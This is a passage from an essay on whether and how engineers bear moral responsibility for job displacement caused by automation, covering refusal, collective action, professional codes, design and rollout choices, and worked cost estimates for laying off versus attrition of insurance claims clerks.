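If an engineer refuses to automate claims processing, her replacement may be less skilled and build software that wrongly rejects claims, or may care less about the clerks who would lose their jobs. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more enthusiastically. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought this reasoning ignored how important George's convictions are to his life.

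Norbert Wiener thought of keeping his work secret but decided that his ideas "belonged to the times rather than to myself". He reasoned that if he didn't publish them, others would, perhaps with less attention to the dangers.

An engineer who accepts a job for this reason has to use her influence, because her presence alone does nothing for the clerks. Suppose she has a one-in-five chance of persuading the insurer to make 40 of its 100 cuts by not replacing people who leave. On average, this spares existing clerks a loss of $80,000, but leaves fewer openings for new applicants.

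An engineer's influence may also be smaller than she hopes. Noble describes a system from the 1940s that recorded a skilled machinist's movements as he made a part, then repeated them. General Electric and other companies abandoned it in favour of numerical control, in which a programmer in an office wrote the instructions. Noble argues that managers disliked the recording system because it still relied on the machinists' skill. Engineers had invented a system that left more of the work to machinists, but managers decided whether to use it.

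**Many engineers acting together.** Suppose a project has ten specialists and needs at least seven to continue, so it stops if four refuse to work on it. One engineer's decision therefore changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other nine refuse. If each of them independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of this is less than 1 percent. If each has a 30 percent chance, it is about 27 percent.

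Loi's claim is therefore reasonable for an engineer who acts alone, but it does not hold for a profession whose members might act together. In 1975, the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined 100 hungry bandits who each steal one bean from every villager's bowl of 100 beans. No single bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet the villagers lose their lunch. It would be strange if none of the bandits had done anything wrong.

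Collective refusal has drawbacks too. A competitor in another country may do the work anyway, and if nobody does, customers or patients lose the benefits. Engineers could instead use their combined strength to bargain for the people their work will displace, asking for terms such as long notice and paid retraining. The West Coast dockworkers did something similar for themselves. They could have held up new machinery for years, but traded that power for guaranteed pay and better pensions. Bargaining for others is harder to organise, however, than bargaining for oneself.

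### Responsibility shared by many people

No one in the chain from researcher to legislator controls the whole outcome of automation, so each can say that someone else is responsible, often with some justification. Ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

People who work on AI disagree about their own responsibility. In the interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a developer called Divya first said that no specific group was responsible for bias in AI systems, then said that only developers with knowledge of the data could remove it. Another developer, Manish, argued that developers could not blame the data. Bias is easier for developers to correct than displacement, since they can change a model but cannot give a clerk her job back. Still, Divya's second answer is a good way to approach displacement, because it begins with what each person knows and can change.

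By that standard, the insurer's managers have the most responsibility for how the clerks lose their jobs, because they control the timing and the terms. The product engineer knows earlier than most people what the software will be able to do and has some influence over its design. A researcher who published the underlying method years ago can do much less.

Someone with a small share of the responsibility can still have a duty to help. If three people see a child fall into a pond, each has a full duty to help, even though the other two could do it. A person can also have a duty to help without being to blame. The product engineer may have done nothing wrong, but if she is the only one who knows that the department will close next spring, she is in the best position to make sure the clerks find out.

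Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, describe technologists as "an important class of moral actor" and emphasise that technologists can provide benefits that others cannot or have chosen not to provide. This makes technologists more responsible, but it is not a reason to hold back. For example, an engineer who could build a better cancer test has a reason to build it that her neighbour does not.

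### The case for leaving it to governments

Those who think governments should deal with displacement have good reasons. A government can tax the people who gain and support those who lose, regardless of which machine caused the loss. It can look at the whole labour market, and voters can remove it. Engineers are not elected, and if each decided which jobs deserved protection, the result would probably be arbitrary. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that AI's effects on work depend mainly on legal and economic conditions, company strategy and political decisions.

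The obvious reply is that governments often fail to do their part. Fourteen years after Wiener's letter, The Harvard Crimson (1963) reported from a union convention that the US government still had no coherent approach to automation. The labour secretary spoke to delegates mainly about better education. Reuther defended a shorter working week as a "negative defense mechanism" that unions needed because society was not dealing with unemployment.

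But a government's failure does not automatically pass its duties to engineers. An engineer who withholds a useful product because benefits are too low deprives customers who did not cause the problem. She may also be unable to tell whether support is good enough. Marshall's ban applies only where there is no basic income "or the like", and he does not specify how much support would qualify. A Danish engineer may sell her software to an insurer in Florida, where displaced clerks get much less support than they would in Denmark. If the rule is about harm, it should depend on the support available where the clerks live.

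Governments also need to know what is coming, and engineers can often judge better than legislators how soon a system will be able to handle insurance claims unaided. That governments should provide the remedy is a good argument against refusing to build, but it also gives engineers another reason to tell governments what they know.

### Employers' instructions

An employed engineer has agreed to follow her employer's reasonable instructions. An instruction to automate a lawful business is usually legitimate, unlike an order to hide a dangerous fault. The company may also know things she doesn't, such as whether it must cut costs to avoid going bankrupt and dismissing everyone.

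An engineer who is instructed to automate jobs is still partly responsible for what she does. The instruction is a reason to do the work, but it carries less weight the more serious and certain the harm is. In most cases she can do as she is told and still say what she expects to happen. Going to the press or a union with confidential plans is much harder to justify, unless the company is breaking the law or deceiving its staff.

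Refusing is also much harder for some engineers than for others. Wiener was a famous professor at MIT and could turn down General Electric without losing his salary. An engineer whose right to stay in the country depends on her job would give up much more. A duty for the whole profession has to be one that its less secure members can reasonably carry out.

### Uncertainty about the effects

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes forecasts ranging from a smooth transition to almost total unemployment, and quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who does not expect the change to be very different from earlier technological revolutions. Engineers have no special ability to settle this dispute. Wiener understood automatic control as well as anyone of his time but was still wrong about unemployment, which depends on wages, spending and new industries as much as on machines.

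An engineer can predict the effects of her own product better than she can predict what will happen to the whole economy. If an insurer is buying software to reduce a department from 100 people to 40, the number is probably in the business plan. Wiener's predictions followed this pattern, since his warning to the typographers was right but his forecast for the whole economy was wrong.

Uncertainty also matters less when an action is cheap. Suppose an engineer spends $1,000 worth of her time raising the matter with the insurer, and this has a one-in-twenty chance of getting 100 clerks six months' notice, which would save each of them $3,000. The expected benefit is $15,000. Even if the true chance of success were ten times lower, the expected benefit would be $1,500, which is still more than the cost. Stopping the project would cost customers $2 million a year, so she would need much better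 evidence to justify it.

### What the professional codes say

Three American-based organisations publish the codes that engineers and programmers cite most often. All three codes put the public interest first, but none includes guidance on what an engineer should do about displacement.

In the code of ethics that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) revised in 2020, members promise to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also promise to improve people's understanding of what new technologies, including intelligent systems, can do and how they may affect society. The code mentions employment only in a rule against harming other people's jobs through false or malicious actions. That rule would not cover an engineer who honestly builds software that replaces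 a colleague.

The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computing professionals, counts everyone as a stakeholder in computing and gives priority to less advantaged people when interests conflict. It defines harm as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones, and says those responsible for unintended harm should undo or reduce it as far as possible. Members should assess the effects of their systems thoroughly, and leaders should improve the quality of working life. The code's examples of harm include injury and damage to property, reputation and the environment, but not the loss of a livelihood.

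The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) also puts the public's safety, health and welfare first, and requires engineers to be "faithful agents or trustees" for their employers and clients. Engineers must notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property. No similar rule applies when a project endangers people's incomes.

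An engineer could argue that "welfare" includes having a job. That is a natural reading, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, because cheaper insurance is good for public welfare too. The codes were not written as a complete guide to conflicts between groups of the public. They are clearest about dangers such as a collapsing bridge, where hardly anyone gains from the harm.

Professional codes have limited force. The ACM can expel a member who breaks its rules, but it cannot stop her from writing software, and most programmers do not need a licence. A more specific rule could still be useful. If a code required members to report expected job losses to the client before a system goes into use, an engineer could raise the subject without appearing disloyal, and her employer could not easily replace her with a member who would keep quiet.

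### Four duties of different strength

People who disagree about whether engineers are responsible for displacement often have different duties in mind. One is to find out whom a project may put out of work and take them into account. Another is to warn people who could prepare for the displacement or prevent some of the harm. A third is to change the product or propose a different way of introducing it, and a fourth is to refuse the work.

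| Duty | Best argument for it | Best argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | A careful engineer finds out whom her work affects | Governments are better placed to judge the effects |
| Warn | She may know what is coming before others do | Confidentiality, and the harm done by false alarms |
| Redesign | She can sometimes reduce the harm at little cost | Managers decide, and customers may lose benefits |
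| Refuse | She should not take part in a serious wrong | Someone else may do the work, and its benefits may be large |

Nearly all the objections fail to show that engineers may ignore displacement. Considering it takes little effort, employers seldom forbid it, and the fact that someone else could do the work is no reason for an engineer to remain ignorant of its effects. Someone who thinks governments alone should provide the remedy could argue that an engineer may ignore displacement, as a baker may ignore what cheaper bread does to rival bakers. That argument is more plausible for a minor improvement to a spreadsheet than for a product meant to replace a department.

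The duty to warn depends on how much the engineer knows that others don't. If the insurer has already told its clerks, she has little to add. Otherwise, she should normally begin with the insurer or her own employer, since they can give notice and arrange other work. Wiener's public predictions of ruin made it easier for others to dismiss what he got right, so she should describe what the system can do and how confident she is, and leave forecasts of national unemployment to people who study it.

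Engineers have a duty to redesign a product only if they have some influence over it and an alternative would keep most of its benefits. Loi's argument has little force here, because an engineer who stays on a project can change it in ways that her replacement might not. If somebody else would otherwise do the work, that is a reason for her to use her influence. The duty is weaker if the alternative would make the product much more expensive or less safe.

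The main arguments for a general duty to refuse work that displaces people are Marshall's, from Aristotle and Kant, and both hold only if displacement does more harm overall than the evidence now shows. A narrower duty is easier to defend. An engineer should refuse to deceive workers about what a system is for. She may also have to refuse a project when she has good evidence that it will do grave harm with little benefit, and that her refusal, alone or with others, would prevent some of that harm.

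Outside those cases, some engineers may still choose other work because they don't want to put people out of a job. Solomon (2011), a philosopher answering a question about careers and human well-being, notes that a utilitarian might require people to choose the job that does the most good, while many other moral theorists would call that choice praiseworthy but optional. Giving up a good salary to avoid displacing workers can be seen the same way, so others can admire an engineer who does it without thinking that a colleague who stays has done wrong.

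## What engineers can change in design and rollout

An engineer who agrees to build an insurer's claims software can still affect what happens to the clerks, whether or not she has a duty to. She has more influence over some choices than others.

| Choice | Who usually decides | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to automate | The client and product managers | Propose another task, such as one with a backlog |
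| What role people keep | Engineers and designers, within the client's requirements | Settle what a clerk sees, checks and can overrule |
| When to release it | Managers | Build the system in parts that the client can introduce gradually |
| What to measure | Mostly engineers | Test clerks and software together, as well as the software alone |
| What to tell workers | The employer | Give the employer a plain account of what the system will do, and when |
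| Notice, severance pay and benefits | Employers, unions and governments | Very little |

The measure a team chooses influences many of its other design choices. If the team aims to raise the share of claims that the software settles without a person, every improvement takes work from clerks. Aiming for fewer wrong decisions instead gives the team a reason to find out what clerks are good at. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) criticises AI researchers for chasing benchmark scores that leave out the effect on work.

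A fair test can also show that AI does the work better without the clerks. *Method, Mind, and Morality* cites a review of dozens of experiments by Vaccaro and co-authors, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than AI alone.

Employers often have the figures engineers need to estimate how a robot will affect jobs. The companies in *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2020) calculated how much labour a new robot would displace, and some had already cut staff. The study recommends considering such effects during design, when engineers can still choose whether a robot extends what people can do or replaces them.

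### Estimating the effect on jobs

Klinova and Korinek (2021), in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, set out seven questions that developers can use to judge how a system will affect the demand for workers, without any training in economics. They try the questions on two examples:

| Question | Customer service chatbot | Driverless grocery delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses work, and where? | Service agents, many in the US, India and the Philippines | Delivery workers, often self-employed |
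| Who gains work, and where? | Engineers and sales staff, fewer in number and mostly graduates | Similar staff, plus people who pack and load orders |
| Will customers buy more? | Perhaps, if prices fall | More deliveries, but hardly more food |
| What happens to suppliers? | They sell less office space and equipment, unless the company grows | Little change |
| What happens to competitors? | They may lose customers and cut staff | Car sales and public transport may suffer |
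| What happens to related businesses? | Little change | Small vendors outside shops may lose trade |
| How will wages adjust? | Down for less skilled workers, up for AI engineers | The same, but some drivers can become packers |

Who gains or loses jobs, and where, matters as much as the number of jobs, because a new job for a software engineer in California doesn't help a displaced call-centre worker in Manila.

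Klinova and Korinek also warn that a tool that assists workers can still eliminate some of their jobs. If an assistant lets each of 200 clerks handle 10 percent more claims, the insurer can process the same number of claims with about 182 clerks. All 200 keep their jobs only if the number of claims also rises by 10 percent.

The answers give the direction of each effect but not its size. They also leave out speed, since Klinova and Korinek assume that displaced workers will find other jobs "after an adjustment period". An engineer worried about that period also has to ask how many people the system will displace each year and how many similar jobs nearby employers are likely to offer.

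The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, published a longer checklist in 2023. *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* lists 10 signs that a system may help workers and 18 that it may harm them, along with 15 recommended practices for organisations that create AI and 17 for those that use it. Claims software would probably raise productivity, which the guidelines list as a good sign, with the caveat that it can displace workers. It would also show at least two of the warning signs, because it eliminates a job's core tasks and reduces the chance to learn on the job. Designers can easily miss the loss of learning because the people it harms don't work there yet.

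One recommendation is for engineers to take extra precautions when selling to places where workers have little protection, as the Danish engineer with a customer in Florida would have to.

The checklist is not precise enough to help engineers choose between two designs. According to Partnership on AI's *Step 2*, users should mark a sign as present unless its likelihood is zero, so nearly any workplace product will show several warnings. Partnership on AI also acknowledges that companies seek some of these warning signs for profit. A warning that software eliminates clerks' tasks gives no new information to a manager who wants fewer clerks.

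Meera Sampath and Pramod Khargonekar rank companies by what they want from automation, in a scheme they call socially responsible automation. Mayor describes its four levels in an article for MIT Sloan:

| Level | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut labour costs | None given |
| 1 | Improve performance, with people filling gaps in what machines can do | Amazon warehouses, where robots carry bins and people pick goods |
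| 2 | Develop workers' abilities | Toyota, where workers perfect a process by hand before machines take it over |
| 3 | Create more and better jobs | Marlin Steel, which moved from bagel baskets to custom products |

Sampath agreed when a moderator asked whether most companies were stuck at the bottom level. An engineer might move a product up a level or two by giving people a better role in the work. But the top level, for which Khargonekar (2023) lists new revenue and good jobs as the business goal, requires a company to find new customers. Marlin Steel's managers could look for new markets when demand for baskets fell, but a software supplier cannot look for new markets on an insurer's behalf.

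### What developers think about

Interviews from 2019 suggest that few developers thought about jobs at all. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies developing AI. All six said ethics was useful but that their development practices did not take it into account. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury, often ignored wider effects on society, and left the main responsibility to the user.

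*Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) found much the same in eight interviews about three health-care projects. One analyst working on a tool for detecting social marginalisation accepted that it might distort a region's funding or lead a school to do something useless, "but no one is going to die because of it". By that standard, a lost job hardly counts as harm. Some developers could think of ways their systems might hurt people socially, but had no method for dealing with those harms.

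These studies were very small and took place before most people had heard of generative AI. Developers have probably become more aware since. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with experts who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and most of them mentioned job displacement. Signatories are likely to be more worried than their colleagues, but in a broader survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 46 percent of AI practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83 percent of the public. The question covered all of AI's effects, so the answers are weak evidence of what either group thinks about jobs.

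Software developers have clearer views about tools for their own work. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) draws on a July 2025 survey that asked 860 Microsoft developers where they did and did not want help from AI. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) concludes that AI should complement developers, not replace them, and that developers want systems they can steer so that they stay in control and keep learning. Claims clerks might well ask for the same things, so an engineer could start by considering what she would want from a tool that did part of her own job.

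She should still ask the clerks, who may be less hostile than she expects. In *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024), workers were positive about how automation would affect their skills and neutral about their job security. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026), which surveyed both workers and developers, warns against assuming that developers don't care about meaningful work or that workers oppose technology. Consulting workers is common advice, but *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) finds a gap between that advice and how people build AI systems.

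All of this evidence is about attitudes. A developer who worries about displacement may build the same product as one who does not, especially if the client has already decided what it wants.

### Five defences of automation

Laurel Riek, a roboticist, and Lilly Irani, who studies technology and labour, reply in *The Future Is Rosie* (2025) to five arguments they often hear from other technologists.

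Riek and Irani agree that nobody wants some of the jobs that robots take, such as clearing mines and toxic waste. But they argue that many other jobs are unpleasant because of low pay, a relentless pace or poor equipment, all of which an employer could improve. Workers are the best judges of which parts of a job they would gladly give up.

Another argument is that robots are necessary because employers can't find staff. Riek and Irani reply that shortages often come from bad pay and conditions, which a robot does not fix. That is a good answer where higher pay would bring trained nurses or teachers back to work. It is weaker in a country such as Japan, where the population is ageing and every industry is competing for fewer workers.

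Third, they criticise the promise to "augment" workers instead of replacing them. They cite human resources staff at the bank JPMorgan Chase and perfumers at the fragrance maker Symrise, who worked closely with AI tools meant to assist them. After a year the tools had learned enough to take over key parts of the work, so the workers had automated their own tasks without realising it. Toyota's workers also perfect a process before a machine takes it over, but they know this is the plan. An engineer can at least make sure people know when a tool is learning from them.

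Riek and Irani also challenge technologists' claim that automation creates better jobs. They point to self-service checkouts, where staff run between machines, clearing errors and calming customers. They also describe a German machine shop where skilled workers decide how to use automated tools, while machinists at the American manufacturers Caterpillar and John Deere carry out detailed instructions from engineers. The German example fits the research on German factories, where many workers moved into better tasks after robots arrived. The machines were similar in both countries, so the amount of say workers had probably explains part of the difference.

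Contrary to the final argument, machines may not give everyone more free time. American households bought washing machines and refrigerators but spent no less time on housework, because standards of cleanliness rose. Employers can likewise fill the time a machine saves with more work.

Riek and Irani give good reasons to check each of these arguments against the case at hand before accepting it. But they chose their examples to rebut a point, so these do not show how often automation turns out badly. They also want researchers to slow automation down, and they give little weight to the customers and patients who would have to wait for its benefits.

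### Whether designers can tell what a tool will do

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) think designers can predict, to some extent, whether a tool will assist people or replace them, despite the common objection that nobody can. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, they explain how, using three imagined AI tools for aircraft maintenance.

If a tool guides an untrained person through each repair, airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's expertise. A tool that suggests tests and handles paperwork for a trained mechanic lets the mechanic take on harder faults. It also helps beginners do work that used to require long experience, which may hurt the most experienced mechanics. A tool that trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft takes work from almost no one, because hardly anyone does that work yet.

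Acemoglu and colleagues sort real technologies in a similar way. An electric cable stripper makes an electrician faster, and so does an improved model, but her pay could rise or fall because the price of her work may drop. A cable-laying robot does the job without her. A pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen through the skin, lets a medical technician do what once took several people, so the technician gains but the others may lose. Fibre-optic networks created cabling work that nobody had done before. They consider only this last kind of technology, which creates new tasks, clearly good for workers.

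In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had jobs in specialities that did not exist in 1940. But since 1980 much of the new work has required a degree, while automation has mostly removed factory and clerical work. A tool can therefore create new tasks without helping the people whose tasks are disappearing.

In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone can classify tools this way. He points out that education also helps less skilled people compete with experts. Universal schooling reduced the advantage of those who could already read, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. He also notes that Acemoglu and colleagues are unsure about their own example of a teaching assistant, which "might" lead schools to hire more teachers. He concludes that economists should look for costs that the market fails to price instead of trying to pick good technologies.

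Acemoglu and colleagues concede part of this. They praise Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that advises cleaners and checks whether they have finished a task, but they suspect its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its Flex delivery drivers. The difference is what the designers intended, and Acemoglu and colleagues can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too.

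An engineer does not have to predict everything, but she does know whether her software needs a trained clerk to run it, whether the clerk can overrule it, and whether it sends managers a record of every pause. She can leave the monitoring out, so that adding it later would require somebody to ask and pay for it. Klinova and Korinek compare the remaining uncertainty to climate science, where being unable to trace the exact effect of one company's emissions does not excuse recklessness.

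The payroll data on young American workers give some support to the distinction between tools that assist workers and tools that replace them, since these workers fared worst in jobs where people hand tasks over to AI. But the kind of work, rather than the design of the tools, may explain this pattern.

A bigger obstacle may be that employers do not want the more helpful tool. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that when workers earn more than they could elsewhere, managers can gain by making them easier to replace, even if the new technology lowers total output. They cite evidence that firms target such workers' tasks for automation. Even if an engineer offers the insurer a tool that makes its clerks more valuable, the insurer may prefer one that lets it pay them less.

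### Waiting for people to leave

Suppose new software lets a claims office do the work of 200 people with 60. The insurer could dismiss 140 people at once, or stop replacing those who leave. If 20 percent of the staff leave each year, 160 remain after one year and 128 after two, and the office reaches 60 after about 5.4 years. If 40 percent leave each year, it takes about 2.4 years.

Meanwhile, the insurer pays clerks it no longer needs. Over the whole period, their surplus time adds up to about 304 years of work at the lower turnover rate and 133 at the higher one. The table below assumes that each clerk earns $40,000 a year.

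Immediate layoffs shift the cost to the clerks. *Red Flag # 21*, guidance from Shift, a non-profit that works on business and human rights, cites research in which displaced American workers earned 30 percent less in their next job. Suppose each dismissed clerk spends six months without work, losing $20,000, and then earns $12,000 a year less until she would have left the insurer anyway. On average, she would have stayed about 4.5 more years at the lower turnover rate and 2 years at the higher one.

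| | 20% turnover | 40% turnover |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 60 staff by attrition | 5.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Insurer's cost of waiting | $12.1 million | $5.3 million |
| Loss per dismissed clerk | $68,000 | $38,000 |
| Loss to all 140 dismissed clerks | $9.5 million | $5.3 million |

At 20 percent turnover, the insurer could dismiss the clerks, compensate them in full and still save $2.6 million compared with waiting for them to leave. So if the employer pays that compensation, attrition is not always the best way to protect workers. If it won't pay, attrition protects them much better than layoffs.

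Waiting costs the insurer less if the surplus clerks can do something useful, such as clearing a backlog or calling confused claimants. If that work is worth a quarter of their pay, waiting costs $9.1 million, slightly less than the clerks would lose. Layoffs also do more harm when many employers are cutting jobs at once. Levy Yeyati estimates that, at the peak, each displaced person costs other job seekers 1.29 years of earnings, which would add about $7.2 million to the harm.

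Other considerations favour layoffs with compensation. Thirty percent is probably too high for a typical clerk, since about half of the displaced Americans who moved from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as before. Attrition also harms the people the insurer would otherwise have hired. With 60 staff and 20 percent turnover, it would normally hire about 12 people a year, so a 5.4-year freeze eliminates about 65 openings. At 40 percent turnover, the freeze is shorter but eliminates nearly as many.

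Turnover is also unlikely to stay constant. The clerks with the best prospects tend to leave first, and in a recession hardly anyone leaves. An insurer that promised to rely on attrition might have 90 clerks and few departures, and would then need more than attrition, such as the early retirement and guaranteed pay in the 1960 dock agreement.

The engineer can make it easier to rely on attrition by releasing the software in stages. About 40 clerks will leave in the first year at the lower turnover rate, so the first version could handle just enough simple claims to cover their work. The remaining clerks can catch its mistakes before it moves on to harder claims. If the insurer installs everything at once and dismisses 140 people, it may discover a serious fault after the people who could have corrected it have gone. Shift recommends that company leaders consider a less disruptive pace and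 give workers early notice. Both are easier if an engineer can explain which tasks the software will take over first.

### Cases with a measured result

The best-documented success comes from a Chinese food delivery platform. Couriers there have to phone customers to get into buildings, so those with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and received worse reviews. In 2024 the platform's developers noticed this and added a tool that turns a courier's text into speech and the customer's speech into text. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Chen and co-authors found that the gap in reviews closed and that these couriers then outperformed their colleagues, as their greater experience would suggest. The tool measurably helped these workers by removing a barrier to work, but it did not prevent displacement.

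Other examples have weaker evidence. An assistant for electricians and engineers at Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time needed to write a maintenance report, but Acemoglu and colleagues found no data on its effect on wages. By June 2024, almost 80 percent of US patent examiners had used AI search tools, which may let them study applications more closely or let the office operate with fewer examiners.

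Nokia's 2011 restructuring, which gave staff long notice and help, is the clearest example of a better rollout. According to Mayor, Nokia's factory performance and employee engagement scores, which normally fall during layoffs, held up throughout. The company also found buyers for the plants it was closing and helped staff start businesses with ideas it no longer needed. But managers made these decisions, and the scores do not measure what former workers later earned.

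There is little evidence that a design choice or a staged release has kept people in jobs they would otherwise have lost. There is also no good evidence that the Partnership on AI's checklist or Klinova and Korinek's questions have changed what a company built. An insurer with many offices could test the effect of timing quite cheaply by randomly choosing which offices get the software in stages and which get it all at once, then comparing what the clerks in each group earn over the next five years.
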